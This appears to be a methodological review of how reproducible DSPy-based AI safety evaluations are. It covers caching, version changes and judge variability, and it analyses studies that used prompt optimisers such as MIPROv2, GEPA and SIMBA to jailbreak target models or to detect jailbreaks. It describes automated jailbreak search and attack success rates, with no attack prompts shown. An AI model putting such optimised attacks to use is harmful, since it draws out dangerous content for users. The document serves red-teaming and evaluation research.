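Optimisers also change between versions. Before 3.1.0, settings passed to MIPROv2 at compile time did not affect whether it searched for a prompt without worked examples. Repeating an earlier run under 3.1.0 with the same settings could therefore start a different kind of search. Some entries in the notes are too brief to show what changed. One for 3.0.4 reads only "SIMBA Improvements", so readers have to examine the code.

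DSPy's largest recent change is to the library that sends calls to model providers. In the package description for 3.5.0, Khattab and colleagues state that DSPy now uses its own bundled engines, called lm15, "without a LiteLLM runtime dependency or fallback", and warn of breaking changes to provider options. DSPy's *Typed LM API migration plan* had listed LiteLLM as a fallback for 3.5 and said that most users' programs would keep working unchanged. A team that used the plan to prepare a long-running evaluation would have expected a LiteLLM fallback that 3.5.0 does not have.

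DSPy's developers have also made accidental changes to message wording less likely. In 3.3.0b1, they expanded the tests that compare the exact messages each adapter produces with the expected ones. These tests do not prevent deliberate changes, because developers who change the wording on purpose update the tests to match. The tests also do not cover what a provider does with the messages.

### The cache

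DSPy stores model replies in memory and on disk by default. Before it sends a request, it looks for a stored reply under a key:

> key = hash(model name, messages, temperature and all other arguments except credentials)

A hash is a short code computed from a longer text, and the same text always gives the same code. If DSPy finds a request's hash in its cache, it returns the stored reply without contacting the provider. In an example from DSPy's cache tutorial, the first call took 4.38 seconds and the second took 0.0005 seconds, with no token usage.

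The cache key contains neither the date nor anything about the provider's servers. Suppose a team tests a model in March and repeats the test in June on the same computer. If the requests are identical, DSPy returns the March answers, even if the provider has since pointed the alias to a new snapshot. The two scores will match, but the second doesn't measure the model in June. Likewise, a team that scores its stored answers twice to check whether the judge is consistent will get the first verdicts back.

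Caching also affects attack success rates that count a request as successful if any of several tries succeeds. If a target complies 10% of the time, at least one of ten independent tries will succeed for about 65% of requests. If DSPy caches the first reply, all ten tries return the same answer and the rate stays at 10%. The model would then appear much more resistant to repeated tries than it is.

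Evaluators can force fresh calls by setting `cache=False` on a model or by turning off both the memory and disk caches for the whole session. They can also set the temperature above zero and give each try a different `rollout_id`, a label that DSPy introduced to bypass the cache. DSPy stores the reply for each label separately, so ten labels give ten independent answers. A rerun with the same labels retrieves those ten stored answers, so the team needs new labels or no cache to get new ones.

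The tutorial shows how to replace the cache key with one that uses only the messages. DSPy then returns one model's stored answer when the user asks another model the same question. The example shows the cache's flexibility, but using this key to compare two target models would give the same answers for both.

A cache is useful for replaying a seeded search exactly, but an upgrade can break the replay because any change to a request changes its cache key. The new default temperature in 3.0.4 would have changed the key for every call that relied on the old default. The cache tutorial also predates 3.5.0 and defines the key by the arguments that DSPy sends to LiteLLM, so teams should test whether their old caches still work with the new engines.

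Providers have their own caches, which store the processed beginning of a prompt to save time and money. The model still generates a new answer each time. Turning off DSPy's cache does not affect the provider caches.

### What other tools record

GEPA is also available as a library without DSPy, and it keeps more of the search than a saved DSPy program does. From version 0.1.1, its result includes every candidate with that candidate's score on each validation item and, if the user requests them, the best outputs. A second team could use these scores to check why the winning candidate was selected. DSPy attaches a matching record to the optimised program, but a state-only save omits this record because it writes only the state of the program's modules.

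MLflow, a tool for tracking machine-learning experiments, can log a DSPy program's training and package the result with its dependency versions. This fills much of the gap, but only for teams that set up MLflow before the run.

Inspect, an open-source evaluation harness from the UK AI Security Institute, writes a log of every evaluation by default. For each test item, the log holds the messages, the model's output and the score. It also records the model's settings, the version of Inspect and, if the code is in a Git repository, the commit. This is enough for a second team to re-score the answers with another judge. Inspect caches the model's replies only if the user turns caching on. It does not optimise prompts, so if a team finds its prompt with DSPy and then tests it in Inspect, the log covers only the final test and not the search.

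The table applies this to the inputs of a score. "By default" means that a state-only save in DSPy includes the item.

| Input | Saved by default | Saved only on request | Beyond the user's reach |
|---|---|---|---|
| Program code | Instructions, worked examples and field descriptions | The code itself | None |
| Framework version | Python, DSPy and cloudpickle | GEPA, Optuna and all other packages | None |
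| Optimiser settings and seed | None | Settings, seed, candidates and their scores | None |
| Data split | Worked examples in the final prompt | The full lists of requests | None |
| Proposer model | None | Name, settings and replies; weights if open | Weights of a hosted model |
| Target model | Name and settings, if attached to a module | Messages and answers; weights if open | Weights of a hosted model |
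| Judge | None | Instructions, cut-off and verdicts; weights if open | Weights of a hosted model |
| Serving settings | Temperature and length limit, if set on an attached model | Adapter, session defaults and server address in use | The provider's routing, filters and unannounced changes |
| Date | None | Time of each call | The provider's system as it was that day |

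## Safety studies built on DSPy and what their reports allow others to rerun

A saved DSPy program leaves out much of what a second team needs to rerun a study, so that team has to rely on the published report. Four safety studies built on DSPy differ widely in how much they report. Two used an optimiser to search for prompts that make a model give harmful answers, and the other two used one to search for better prompts for detecting attacks or checking another detector's decisions.

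### Twelve searches against four models

Shamsi and colleagues presented their jailbreaking study in March 2026 at the student research workshop of a computational linguistics conference in Rabat. They ran MIPROv2, GEPA and SIMBA against each of four target models, and they report the mean danger score under the optimised prompt for each of the 12 combinations. The baseline is the same model's mean score under the one-line starting prompt.

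| Target model | Baseline | MIPROv2 | GEPA | SIMBA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3 8B | 0.090 | 0.746 | 0.477 | 0.792 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 0.215 | 0.581 | 0.469 | 0.623 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.046 | 0.103 | 0.236 | 0.347 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.645 | 0.704 | 0.734 | 0.774 |

All 12 optimised scores are above the baseline for the same model. SIMBA reached the highest score on every target. It raised the score most on Qwen 3 8B, by 0.702, and least on Gemini 2.5 Pro, by 0.129.

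The paper's text contradicts this table in several places. Shamsi and colleagues write that GEPA came second and MIPROv2 third on every model. In the table this is true of Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, but MIPROv2 beat GEPA by 0.112 on Llama 4 Maverick and by 0.269 on Qwen 3 8B. The paper also suggests that the ranking reflects how aggressive each search was. That is hard to judge because MIPROv2 ran on its "medium" budget, GEPA on its "light" budget, and SIMBA with its default batch size and number of steps both halved. A difference between two optimisers could come from the algorithms or from how much each one searched.

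The paper also describes the proprietary models as safer at baseline. This is true of Claude Sonnet 4.5, but Gemini 2.5 Pro's baseline of 0.645 is the highest of the four and three times Llama 4 Maverick's. Nor can Gemini 2.5 Pro have refused most requests at baseline, although the example in the appendix is a refusal. Suppose that a refusal scores at most 0.1 and every other answer scores a full 1. If *r* is the share of refusals, then

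> 0.645 ≤ 0.1*r* + (1 − *r*), so *r* ≤ 0.39

A second team therefore has to choose whether to test the table or the text. If it found MIPROv2 ahead of GEPA on Qwen 3 8B, that result would confirm the table but contradict the text.

### How far chance could move the scores

Shamsi and colleagues give no confidence intervals and mention no repeated searches. Readers can still put a limit on one kind of chance error. For scores between 0 and 1 with mean *m*, the standard deviation cannot exceed √(*m*(1 − *m*)), so with *n* independent answers

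> standard error of the mean ≤ √(*m*(1 − *m*)/*n*)

The paper does not give *n* for the final scores. The figures below assume that *n* is 150, the number of requests in the search, and that the two scores in each comparison are independent.

| Comparison | Difference | Largest possible standard error |
|---|---|---|
| SIMBA over baseline, Qwen 3 8B | 0.702 | 0.041 |
| SIMBA over baseline, Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.301 | 0.042 |
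| SIMBA over baseline, Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.129 | 0.052 |
| SIMBA over MIPROv2, Llama 4 Maverick | 0.042 | 0.056 |
| GEPA over MIPROv2, Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.030 | 0.052 |

The increases on Qwen 3 8B and Claude Sonnet 4.5 are many times larger than the error. Selection bias may have inflated the optimised scores, but it could hardly explain increases this large. The increase on Gemini 2.5 Pro is about two and a half times the error, so it is less certain. The last two differences are smaller than the largest possible error, and a repeat could easily reverse them.

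SIMBA's lead is probably more reliable than these single comparisons suggest, because it came first on all four targets. If the three optimisers were equally good and the results independent, the chance of any one winning on all four would be 3 × (1/3)⁴, or about 4%. This is moderate evidence that SIMBA was the strongest of the three with these settings.

None of this includes the variation between searches, which a single score for each combination can't show.

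### Checking the report against the nine inputs

The paper includes the judge's full instructions, both temperatures and the main optimiser settings. The team set the target's temperature and length limit explicitly, so the change of defaults in DSPy 3.0.4 would not affect calls to the target. The table compares what the paper reports with the nine inputs a score depends on.

| Input | Reported | Not reported |
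|---|---|---|
| Program code | The starting instruction and an outline of the search | The code, the DSPy module and the adapter |
| Framework version | "DSPy" | The release and the versions of its dependencies |
| Optimiser settings and seed | Budgets, batch size, number of steps, global seed of 42 | Whether the optimisers received the seed; whether GEPA merged candidates |
| Data split | 150 requests for the search, half from each list | Which requests; whether the final scores came from others |
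| Proposer model | Gemini 2.5 Pro for GEPA | The proposer for MIPROv2 and the rule-writing model for SIMBA |
| Target model | Four model names, with links to the weights of two | Exact identifiers for the hosted models |
| Judge | GPT-5.1, its instructions and its temperature | The exact identifier; how the program extracted the score |
| Serving settings | OpenRouter, temperature 0.7, limit of 5,000 tokens | The host behind each call |
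| Date | None | When the team ran the searches and final tests |

The missing test set matters most for interpreting the scores. Shamsi and colleagues describe 150 "training" requests but report means over an "evaluation set" that they don't define. If the two sets are the same, selection bias may have raised the optimised scores.

Readers can estimate the missing date of the experiments. OpenAI lists only one GPT-5.1 snapshot, whose identifier ends in 2025-11-13, so the judge probably wasn't available much earlier. The paper cites web pages accessed on 16 and 21 December 2025, and the proceedings appeared in March 2026. The experiments therefore probably took place between mid-November 2025 and March 2026, a range too wide to identify the DSPy release or match the results to a particular change in a hosted model.

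The optimised prompts may also have contained worked examples. The paper defines the search as one over system prompts, but MIPROv2 and SIMBA can add examples too, and the team does not state whether it turned this off. A model that receives several examples of harmful compliance may behave quite differently from one that receives only an instruction, so a second team could follow the paper closely and still run a different kind of attack.

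Shamsi and colleagues leave out two more details that could affect the search. They describe the optimisers as working from the judge's score but do not say whether GEPA, which can use written feedback to revise a prompt, also received the short explanation the judge wrote with each score. They also raised the length limit to as much as 8,000 tokens on retries "when needed", without giving the rule. If a retry replaced a refusal, the target would have had another chance to comply.

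To check the judge, the team read 25 randomly chosen answers with their questions and scores, and found that the scores agreed with their own judgement. They do not define agreement. Even if all 25 scores were acceptable, the true rate of unacceptable scores could be as high as 11% at 95% confidence. Seeing the judge's scores may also have influenced the reviewers' opinions. The check makes it less likely that the judge was badly wrong in general, but 25 answers across 16 combinations of model and method are too few to find a problem limited to one combination.

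### What has happened to the models

The study used five models, and three of them ran only on providers' servers.

| Model | Role | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3 8B | Target | Open weights on Hugging Face |
| Llama 4 Maverick | Target | Open weights on Hugging Face |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Target | Retired on 30 November 2026 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | Target and GEPA's proposer | Requests go to Gemini 3.8 Flash from 1 December 2026 |
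| GPT-5.1 | Judge | Shutdown due on 1 April 2027 |

According to Anthropic's *Model deprecations*, Claude Sonnet 4.5 has been retired under both its dated identifier and its shorter alias, and requests to either now fail. Retirement dates in the document apply to the platforms Anthropic operates. Amazon Bedrock and the Google-managed version of Google Cloud set their own dates, so some users may keep access for longer.

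In June 2026, Google's *Gemini deprecations* gave 16 October 2026 as the earliest possible shutdown date for Gemini 2.5 Pro. On 18 September, Google restricted the 2.5 models to people who had already used them, but promised to keep serving the models "until further notice". From that day, a team that had never used Gemini 2.5 Pro could not start a replication through Google's Gemini API. According to a 2 November entry in Releasebot's *Gemini API Updates & Release Notes*, which copies Google's announcements, the model is deprecated and all requests for it go to Gemini 3.8 Flash from 1 December. A model directory's page, *Gemini 2.5 Pro*, gives the same date and replacement.

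This rerouting is riskier for a second team than a retirement that makes requests fail, because an old script that requests gemini-2.5-pro may still receive answers from a model that the study never tested. The substitution would affect both of gemini-2.5-pro's roles in the study.

Replacing the retired targets with newer models would also mean changing the temperature from 0.7. Anthropic recommends Claude Sonnet 5.5 in place of Claude Sonnet 4.5, but its newer models accept only the default temperature. The other replacement, Gemini 3.8 Flash, no longer has sampling settings, according to the November announcement in Releasebot.

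The judge, GPT-5.1, is still available, but OpenAI announced on 1 October 2026 that it would shut down both the general model name and the dated snapshot six months later.

### Which repetitions remain possible

Outsiders cannot re-score the study's answers because the paper contains only one short pair of examples for each target. The original team could still do so if it kept the full answers, and it could use the original judge until April 2027. Releasing those answers would let others check the means, calculate attack success rates, and test the paper's claim about "tail risks", the rare but very harmful answers that a mean can hide.

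Others can rerun only the baseline with its original prompt, because the paper includes the starting instruction but not the optimised prompts. Anyone can send that instruction to Qwen 3 8B or Llama 4 Maverick, but without the list of 150 requests they would have to draw a new sample. If the team published the optimised prompts, others could rerun the six for these two open-weight models. To rerun the six for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, they would also need a platform that still serves the original models.

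Until April 2027, a second team can repeat the optimisation for four of the original 12 combinations by running MIPROv2 and SIMBA against the two open-weight models with GPT-5.1 as the judge. GEPA needs a new proposer. With SIMBA's other settings at their defaults, each SIMBA search would need up to about 1,600 answers from the target and as many verdicts from the judge.

A second team could still use such a search to test whether an ordinary DSPy optimiser can raise Qwen 3 8B's danger score far above 0.09, which is probably the paper's most important finding. The search would not test whether 0.792 is the right score, because too many inputs are missing. The corresponding finding for Claude Sonnet 4.5 is already much harder to check.

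### Separating the program from the optimiser

*Red-Teaming Language Models with DSPy* (2024), from the company Haize Labs, optimises a program that attacks Vicuna, an open-weight chat model. The program has five layers, each of which writes or refines an attack, and it sends the result to Vicuna. Another language model judges Vicuna's answers, and MIPRO uses those judgements to improve the program.

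Haize Labs measured the attack success rate in three conditions:

| Condition | Attack success rate |
|---|---|
| Harmful requests sent as they were | 10% |
| Five-layer program before optimisation | 26% |
| Five-layer program after optimisation | 44% |

The middle condition separates the effect of writing the program, which added 16 percentage points, from the effect of optimising it, which added another 18. Without that condition, readers might have credited the optimiser with the whole 34-point increase.

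The summary that accompanies the code does not give the number of requests, on which the strength of the evidence depends. If Haize Labs used 50 requests in each condition, the standard error of the 18-point gain would be about 9 points, and chance could plausibly explain much of the gain. With 500 requests, the standard error would be about 3 points. The summary also leaves out the judge's name, the version of Vicuna and the DSPy release.

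Unlike Shamsi and colleagues, Haize Labs published its code, so a second team can look there for some of these details. The team should use the version from around April 2024, when Haize Labs appears to have published its blog post, because the repository changed as late as February 2025. It would also need an old DSPy release, since current ones include MIPROv2 instead of the original MIPRO. Rerunning the saved attacker requires the model that writes the attacks, Vicuna and the judge. Shamsi and colleagues' design uses the proposer only during the search.

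Haize Labs called the result exciting but "by no means the SOTA" (state of the art), and reported almost no tuning except to fit its computing budget. The experiment is best read as an early demonstration that DSPy could automate this kind of attack, and is weaker evidence of how vulnerable Vicuna was.

### Prompts that the provider blocked

Safety researchers also use DSPy to build defences. In *Is It Time To Treat Prompts As Code?*, Lemos, Alves and Ferraz (2025) used it in a program that detects jailbreak attempts with GPT-4o mini on Microsoft's Azure platform. They drew equal numbers of jailbreaks and ordinary prompts from a public collection, using 50 prompts for training, 60 for development and 50 for testing.

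The team had planned to optimise either the instruction or the worked examples, but Azure's content filter blocked most of the requests and ended the search for instructions. They therefore optimised only the examples, using an optimiser that tries random sets and keeps the highest-scoring one. The filter also blocked some test prompts, and the number varied between conditions.

| Program | Accuracy | Precision | Recall | Blocked |
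|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hand-written prompt | 59.00% | 72.40% | 100% | 4 |
| DSPy program, unoptimised | 82.90% | 77.70% | 82.35% | 8 |
| DSPy program, optimised | 93.18% | 86.36% | 100% | 6 |
| DSPy program with voting, unoptimised | 90.00% | 89.20% | 92.60% | 2 |

Recall is the share of jailbreaks that the program flags, and precision is the share of flagged prompts that are jailbreaks. With six prompts blocked, 44 remain, and only one set of counts fits all three of the optimised program's percentages: 19 jailbreaks correctly flagged, none missed, three false alarms and 22 ordinary prompts correctly passed. If the test set was also half jailbreaks, it had 25, and the six blocked prompts were all jailbreaks. The program's recall over the full test set would then be 19 out of 25, or 76%. The reported 100% leaves out the six prompts that the filter stopped, and Lemos and colleagues acknowledge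 that blocking partly explains the high recall.

The same arithmetic shows a mistake in the results for the hand-written prompt. With 100% recall, every error is a false alarm. False alarms make up 27.6% of the flagged prompts, so they can make up at most 27.6% of all the prompts the model answered. Accuracy on those prompts must be at least 72.4%, but the reported figure is 59%. Even if the four blocked prompts were counted as errors, accuracy would still be at least 66.6%. The reported rise in accuracy from 59% to 93% is therefore unreliable, although the improvement in precision could still be real.

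A second team would need GPT-4o mini behind the same Azure filter, with the same settings. If Azure has since changed the filter, a different set of prompts will reach the model and every percentage may change, even if the model is the same. Until OpenAI shuts down GPT-4o mini on its own platform on 14 January 2027, a team could query the model there, but without Azure's filter.

### One average from many optimised prompts

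A guardrail is a classifier that screens what people send to an AI system. Faulkner, Akpinar and Dressman (2026), in *CorrectGuard*, studied how to estimate whether a guardrail's decisions are right when privacy rules prevent people from reading the inputs. In one part of the study, GPT-5.4 received an input, the guardrail's decision on it and ten worked examples, and answered with a single letter for "correct" or "incorrect".

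The team collected 13 safety datasets and tested on each one in turn, using the other 12 to choose the prompt. This is more demanding than holding out random items because none of the test dataset is used to choose the prompt. The table gives the average accuracy over the 13 tests for three kinds of prompt.

| Guardrail | Fixed prompt | Fixed instruction, optimised examples | Optimised instruction and examples |
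|---|---|---|---|
| Granite Guardian 3.1 2B | 0.840 | 0.825 | 0.819 |
| Qwen3Guard 8B | 0.761 | 0.789 | 0.777 |
| GPT-OSS-Safeguard 20B | 0.815 | 0.827 | 0.811 |

Faulkner and colleagues write that optimising only the examples gave the highest accuracy for all three guardrails, but in their table the fixed prompt did better for Granite Guardian. The three kinds of prompt differ by at most 0.028 in accuracy, and the paper does not report repeated searches, so the ranking of the prompts could change in a second run.

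For the last column, the team ran MIPROv2 separately for each of the 13 held-out datasets and three guardrails, a total of 39 searches, and the optimised instruction varied across datasets. The score of 0.819 therefore measures the procedure's average performance rather than that of a single prompt. Rerunning this result with frozen prompts would require all 13 prompts for that guardrail, each paired with its held-out dataset.

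Any two of these searches for the same guardrail shared 11 of their 12 source datasets. The differences between their instructions could come from the one dataset that changed or from chance. Faulkner and colleagues ran only one search for each held-out dataset, so they can't separate these causes without repeating the search on identical data.

The claim is about the procedure, so the natural way to test it is to run the optimisation again. The paper gives the dataset names, the split proportions, the starting instruction for MIPROv2 and the GPT-5.4 settings, including a temperature of 1.0. It does not give the DSPy release, the optimiser's budget or the optimised instructions. Because of industry involvement in the code, the team did not release it with the submission but promised to do so during peer review. Without the code, a second team could most closely repeat the fixed-prompt condition,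 whose template is in the appendix, but would have to choose its own ten examples.

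## Experiments on prompts, repeated runs and judges

Most scores in the four DSPy safety studies come from a single search and a single test. Researchers test how much such a score can vary by holding the model version fixed and changing the prompt, repeating the run or changing the judge. The largest of these experiments to use DSPy changed the prompt and measured capability rather than safety.

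### Five prompting methods on the same models

HELM (Holistic Evaluation of Language Models) is a framework that scores models on many benchmarks, normally with one fixed prompt configuration. In *Structured Prompts Improve Evaluation of Language Models*, Aali, Mohsin and colleagues (2025) used DSPy to vary the prompts and HELM to score the answers. They tested Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Gemini 2.0 Flash, GPT-4o, o3 Mini, Llama 3.3 70B and Qwen3 4B, and gave the exact identifier of each. Of the seven benchmarks, three cover general reasoning and mathematics and four cover medicine. Each benchmark has between 308 and 1,000 test questions.

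| Prompting method | What the model receives | Average accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| HELM baseline | HELM's instruction | 60.5% |
| Zero-Shot Predict | The same instruction in DSPy's format | 61.4% |
| Zero-Shot CoT | The same, with a request to reason step by step | 66.2% |
| BFRS and MIPROv2 | Step-by-step reasoning plus what the optimiser selects | 66.3% (mean of the two) |

BFRS tries random sets of worked examples and keeps the best one. On average, the two optimisers added almost nothing to step-by-step reasoning, but there were exceptions. For example, on IFEval, a test of instruction following, MIPROv2 raised Qwen3 4B's score from 75.3% to 78.8%.

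Accuracy rose by an average of 6 percentage points when each model used its best prompt, with gains ranging from 2.3 points for o3 Mini to 12.6 for Qwen3 4B. Aali and colleagues kept the test questions away from the optimisers, but they picked each model's best method by its test score, which introduces a little selection bias. This bias can't explain much of the gain, because giving every model the step-by-step prompt adds 5.7 points.

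The order of the models changed on five of the seven benchmarks. Three of the changes show how much the strength of this evidence varies:

| Benchmark | Models compared | HELM baseline | Best prompt for each |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Flash | 81.1% and 84.0% | 90.7% and 84.2% |
| MMLU-Pro | Claude 3.7 Sonnet and o3 Mini | 76.3% and 77.1% | 80.6% and 78.4% |
| MedCalc-Bench | Claude 3.7 Sonnet and o3 Mini | 21.0% and 34.0% | 35.3% and 34.7% |

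Most of the 95% confidence intervals on these scores are about ±2 to 3 points. GPT-4o's new lead on GSM8K is well outside that range. On MMLU-Pro, chance could explain both the old lead and the new one. On MedCalc-Bench the models are now effectively tied, but the disappearance of a 13-point gap matters more than which model ranks first.

DSPy's format alone also changed scores. Zero-Shot Predict and the HELM baseline use the same instruction, and their averages differ by less than a point, but some individual scores changed substantially in both directions. On GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, Llama 3.3 70B went from 40.4% to 55.8%. On GSM8K, Gemini 2.0 Flash fell from 84.0% to 77.3%. A new DSPy release that changes the adapter's wording could plausibly shift individual scores in the same way.

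These benchmarks have definite correct answers, so the study avoids the variation that a model judge would add, but it can't show whether step-by-step reasoning would make a model more or less likely to refuse a harmful request.

### Prompt changes in safety tests

Machado, Macedo and colleagues (2025), in *A methodological analysis of prompt perturbations*, ran a comparable experiment on safety. They sent the 520 harmful requests in the public AdvBench list to seven open-weight models and added or removed parts of the prompt, including a system prompt that asks the model to be cautious and harmless. The table shows the attack success rate for one type of attack with and without this system prompt. The team had no usable data for one of the seven models in this comparison.

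| Model | With the system prompt | Without it | Statistically significant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 1.53% | 6.53% | Yes |
| Llama 2 7B | 22.11% | 31.15% | Yes |
| mistral-7b-anthropic | 8.26% | 16.53% | Yes |
| zephyr-7b-sft-full | 96.15% | 92.88% | Yes |
| zephyr-7b-dpo-full | 11.73% | 10.38% | No |
| mistral-7b-sft-constitutional-ai | 84.8% | 84.03% | No |

Removing the system prompt made three models clearly less safe and one slightly safer, so evaluators cannot correct for a different prompt by adding a fixed amount to every score. Other parts of the prompt mattered far more. Removing an answer-format template lowered zephyr-7b-sft-full's rate from 96.15% to zero.

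The results also show roughly how much a rate varies when the prompt stays the same. One Llama 2 configuration appears in three of the paper's comparisons, with rates of 22.11%, 23.07% and 24.23% (115, 120 and 126 successes out of 520). These are probably separate runs, because the team sampled Llama 2 at temperature 0.6. A two-point difference on this model is therefore weak evidence of a real effect, but the nine-point rise without the system prompt is much harder to attribute to chance.

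Technical settings that a paper may not mention can affect results as much as a prompt's wording. *LLM-Safety Evaluations Lack Robustness* (Beyer, Xhonneux and colleagues, 2025) tested one attack algorithm against Llama 3.1 8B under several setups that a careful researcher might choose. The attack success rate was 77% with Meta's chat template, the text that marks the start and end of each conversation turn, and 85% with the Hugging Face library's template. Storing the weights in 8-bit form, with Meta's template, gave 71%, and leaving out the system message gave 47%. A company that hosts an open-weight model may make some of these choices for the evaluator, so two teams that send the same prompt to "Llama 3.1 8B" through different hosts may get different rates.

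### Repeating the search with another seed

Aali and colleagues ran each optimiser once, with a fixed seed and at temperature 0. They calculated their confidence intervals by resampling the test questions, and they acknowledge that this leaves out the variation between searches. If the two kinds of error are independent, they combine as follows:

> variance of a reported score = variance between searches + variance from the test questions

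Suppose the true quality of the selected prompt varies between seeds with a standard deviation of 0.05, and a test on 1,000 questions has a standard error of 0.015. The combined standard deviation is √(0.05² + 0.015²), or about 0.052. The published interval would be about ±0.03, but a second team rerunning the search should expect a score within about ±0.10 of the long-run average.

One result in the study suggests that a single search can produce a much worse prompt than the plain one. On MMLU-Pro, Llama 3.3 70B scored 68.5% with the plain step-by-step prompt and 56.5% with the prompt from MIPROv2. The optimiser had only 35 validation questions, so each candidate's score had a standard error of about 8 percentage points. The search may have picked a poor prompt by chance, or MIPROv2 may work badly with this model. Repeating the search with several more seeds would separate these explanations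 at little cost, since the most expensive search in the study cost less than $10.

Opsahl-Ong et al. and Khattab et al. repeated optimiser runs, but only on capability tasks. The safety studies don't measure how much an optimised safety score varies between seeds.

Even five repeats would give only a rough estimate of how much scores vary between runs. If five scores had a standard deviation of 0.05, the 95% confidence interval for the true standard deviation would run from about 0.03 to 0.14, assuming the scores are normally distributed. Readers would still have enough information to avoid treating a difference of 0.03 between two optimisers as established.

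### Why temperature 0 does not guarantee the same answer

Identical requests at temperature 0 often produce different answers, even though the choice of words involves no randomness. *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, a September 2025 post by the AI company Thinking Machines, explains why.

Computers store most numbers with a limited number of digits, so the order in which numbers are added can change the result. For example, (0.1 + 10²⁰) − 10²⁰ gives 0 because rounding discards the 0.1, whereas 0.1 + (10²⁰ − 10²⁰) gives 0.1. A language model adds up a very large number of products for every token, and adding them in a different order can produce slightly different probabilities.

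The same request can give slightly different numbers at different moments, mainly because of how servers group requests. To save time, a server processes several users' requests together as a batch. The size of the batch depends on how busy the server is, and it affects how the server divides up the additions. Another common explanation is that the many cores of a graphics processor finish in an unpredictable order. Thinking Machines found this explanation inadequate, because a processor that repeated the same matrix multiplication 1,000 times gave exactly the same result each time.

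These differences are usually too small to matter. But if the two most likely tokens are almost tied, a tiny change can reverse their order, and the model then continues from a different token. If one token begins a refusal and the other begins an answer, the switch could change the judge's verdict.

A summary on OpenAI's community forum, also titled *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, gives the figures from Thinking Machines' experiment. One prompt sent 1,000 times at temperature 0 to vLLM, a widely used open-source inference server, produced 80 different answers. After Thinking Machines replaced the operations that depend on batch size, all 1,000 answers were identical. The software developer Simon Willison (2025) notes that the company released code that runs Qwen3 8B deterministically on vLLM. Later that month, LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible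 RL Training* (2025) described using the same approach for SGLang, another open-source server.

The experiment counted different wordings of one answer, so it didn't measure how often a refusal turns into compliance. The remedy is available only to teams that run the model themselves or use a provider that has adopted it. Even then, a different processor or software version can change the numbers. Aali and colleagues describe their runs at temperature 0 as deterministic, but for the hosted models this is true only if the providers' servers were deterministic too.

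### Many answers to the same request

*Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing* (Broadwater, 2026) tests how much repeated answers to the same prompt differ in safety. It used 90 prompts from AIR-BENCH 2024, a safety benchmark, on four models. A shallow test collected three answers per prompt at temperature 0. A deep test collected 100 answers per prompt at temperature 0 and fewer at temperatures 0.5 and 0.8. GPT-4o mini judged the answers.

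In the shallow test, Gemma 3N E4B scored 0.978 and GPT-OSS 20B scored 0.989, where 1 is perfectly safe. In the deep test, 19.5% of Gemma's answers and 7.8% of GPT-OSS's counted as failures. Broadwater concludes that shallow testing can hide large differences between models.

The number of answers cannot by itself explain this contrast. More answers make an average more precise, but they do not push it in one direction. Broadwater's scoring gives 1 to a safe answer, 0.5 to an answer that lacks an explicit refusal, and 0 to a harmful or incoherent one. Applied to the deep test, it gives

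> Gemma: 0.805 + 0.5 × 0.1414 ≈ 0.876
>
> GPT-OSS: 0.9218 + 0.5 × 0.0046 ≈ 0.924

If the two tests had differed only in the number of answers, the shallow scores should have been close to these. For Gemma, the gap between 0.978 and 0.876 is about six times the largest standard error expected from 270 independent answers. The tests probably differed in some other way too, perhaps in how the judge or the program assigned the scores.

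Repeated sampling reveals rare failures on individual prompts. If a model fails on a prompt 2% of the time, three answers will all be safe in 94% of tests, but 100 answers will all be safe in only 13%. This explains why the share of prompts with no observed failure fell for every model in the deep test. Collecting many answers is therefore worthwhile when even an occasional failure would be serious.

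Lowering the temperature did not reliably make the models safer. Three of the four models had roughly stable failure rates between temperatures 0 and 0.8, while GPT-OSS's rate fell from about 8% at temperature 0 to 3% at 0.8. Most of its failures at temperature 0 were incoherent answers, so the improvement may have come more from better coherence than from less harm.

Broadwater also cites Larsen (2025), who found that models often switch between refusing and complying with the same harmful request when the seed or temperature changes. One answer per request can still give a fair average over a large list of requests, but it is weak evidence about any one of them.

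### Changing the judge or the definition of failure

Broadwater's data show how much a result can depend on what counts as a failure. The answers and the judge's labels stay the same in every row of this table:

| What counts as a failure | Gemma 3N E4B | GPT-OSS 20B | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful content | 5.36% | 1.26% | 4.25 |
| Harmful content or no explicit refusal | 19.50% | 1.72% | 11.37 |
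| Either of these or incoherent text | 19.50% | 7.82% | 2.49 |

Gemma fails more often under all three definitions, but the ratio between the two models' failure rates ranges from about 2.5 to 11. Much of Gemma's rate comes from one rule in the judge's instructions. If a request has harmful intent, the judge must mark any answer that doesn't explicitly refuse as a non-refusal, even if the answer is safe and academic. A judge without that rule might accept many of the 14% of Gemma's answers labelled as non-refusals. Broadwater checked 100 labels by hand and recommends a further check focused on this boundary.

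Replacing the judge can have a comparably large effect. Beyer and colleagues scored 5,269,564 answers with two widely used judges: the classifier from HarmBench, a benchmark for attacks on language models, and the small fine-tuned judge from StrongREJECT. The resulting attack success rates differed by up to 25% for particular attacks and by up to 24% for particular models. The gap varied even among four models descended from Mistral 7B. Because the gap is not constant, two teams using different judges could reach opposite conclusions about which of two attacks is more successful, even when scoring the same stored answers.

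*Beyond Attack Success Rate* (2026) found a similar problem in a study of the internal model signals that accompany harmful answers. The researchers used three judges on the same 12 combinations of model and attack, and categorised each combination by how the signals related to the verdicts. Replacing the main judge, Llama Guard 3, with GPT-4o left the category unchanged in 8 of the 11 combinations that could be compared. The other judges supported the results for individual answers, but the conclusion for a whole combination sometimes depended on the judge.

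Language-model judges can agree with one another and still be wrong. *Into the Gray Zone* (2026) found that several judges agreed closely but all reported higher attack success rates than human raters did, by 25% for GPT-5 and 15% for Claude Sonnet 4.5. The researchers had expected the judges to miss harmful material in long, scholarly answers, which would have made the rates too low, and only the comparison with human raters showed that they were too high.

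*A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) argues that language-model judges become unreliable when the attack, the target model or the data change. Prompt optimisation is especially prone to this problem because the search produces new prompts and can draw out kinds of answers that were missing from the data used to validate the judge.

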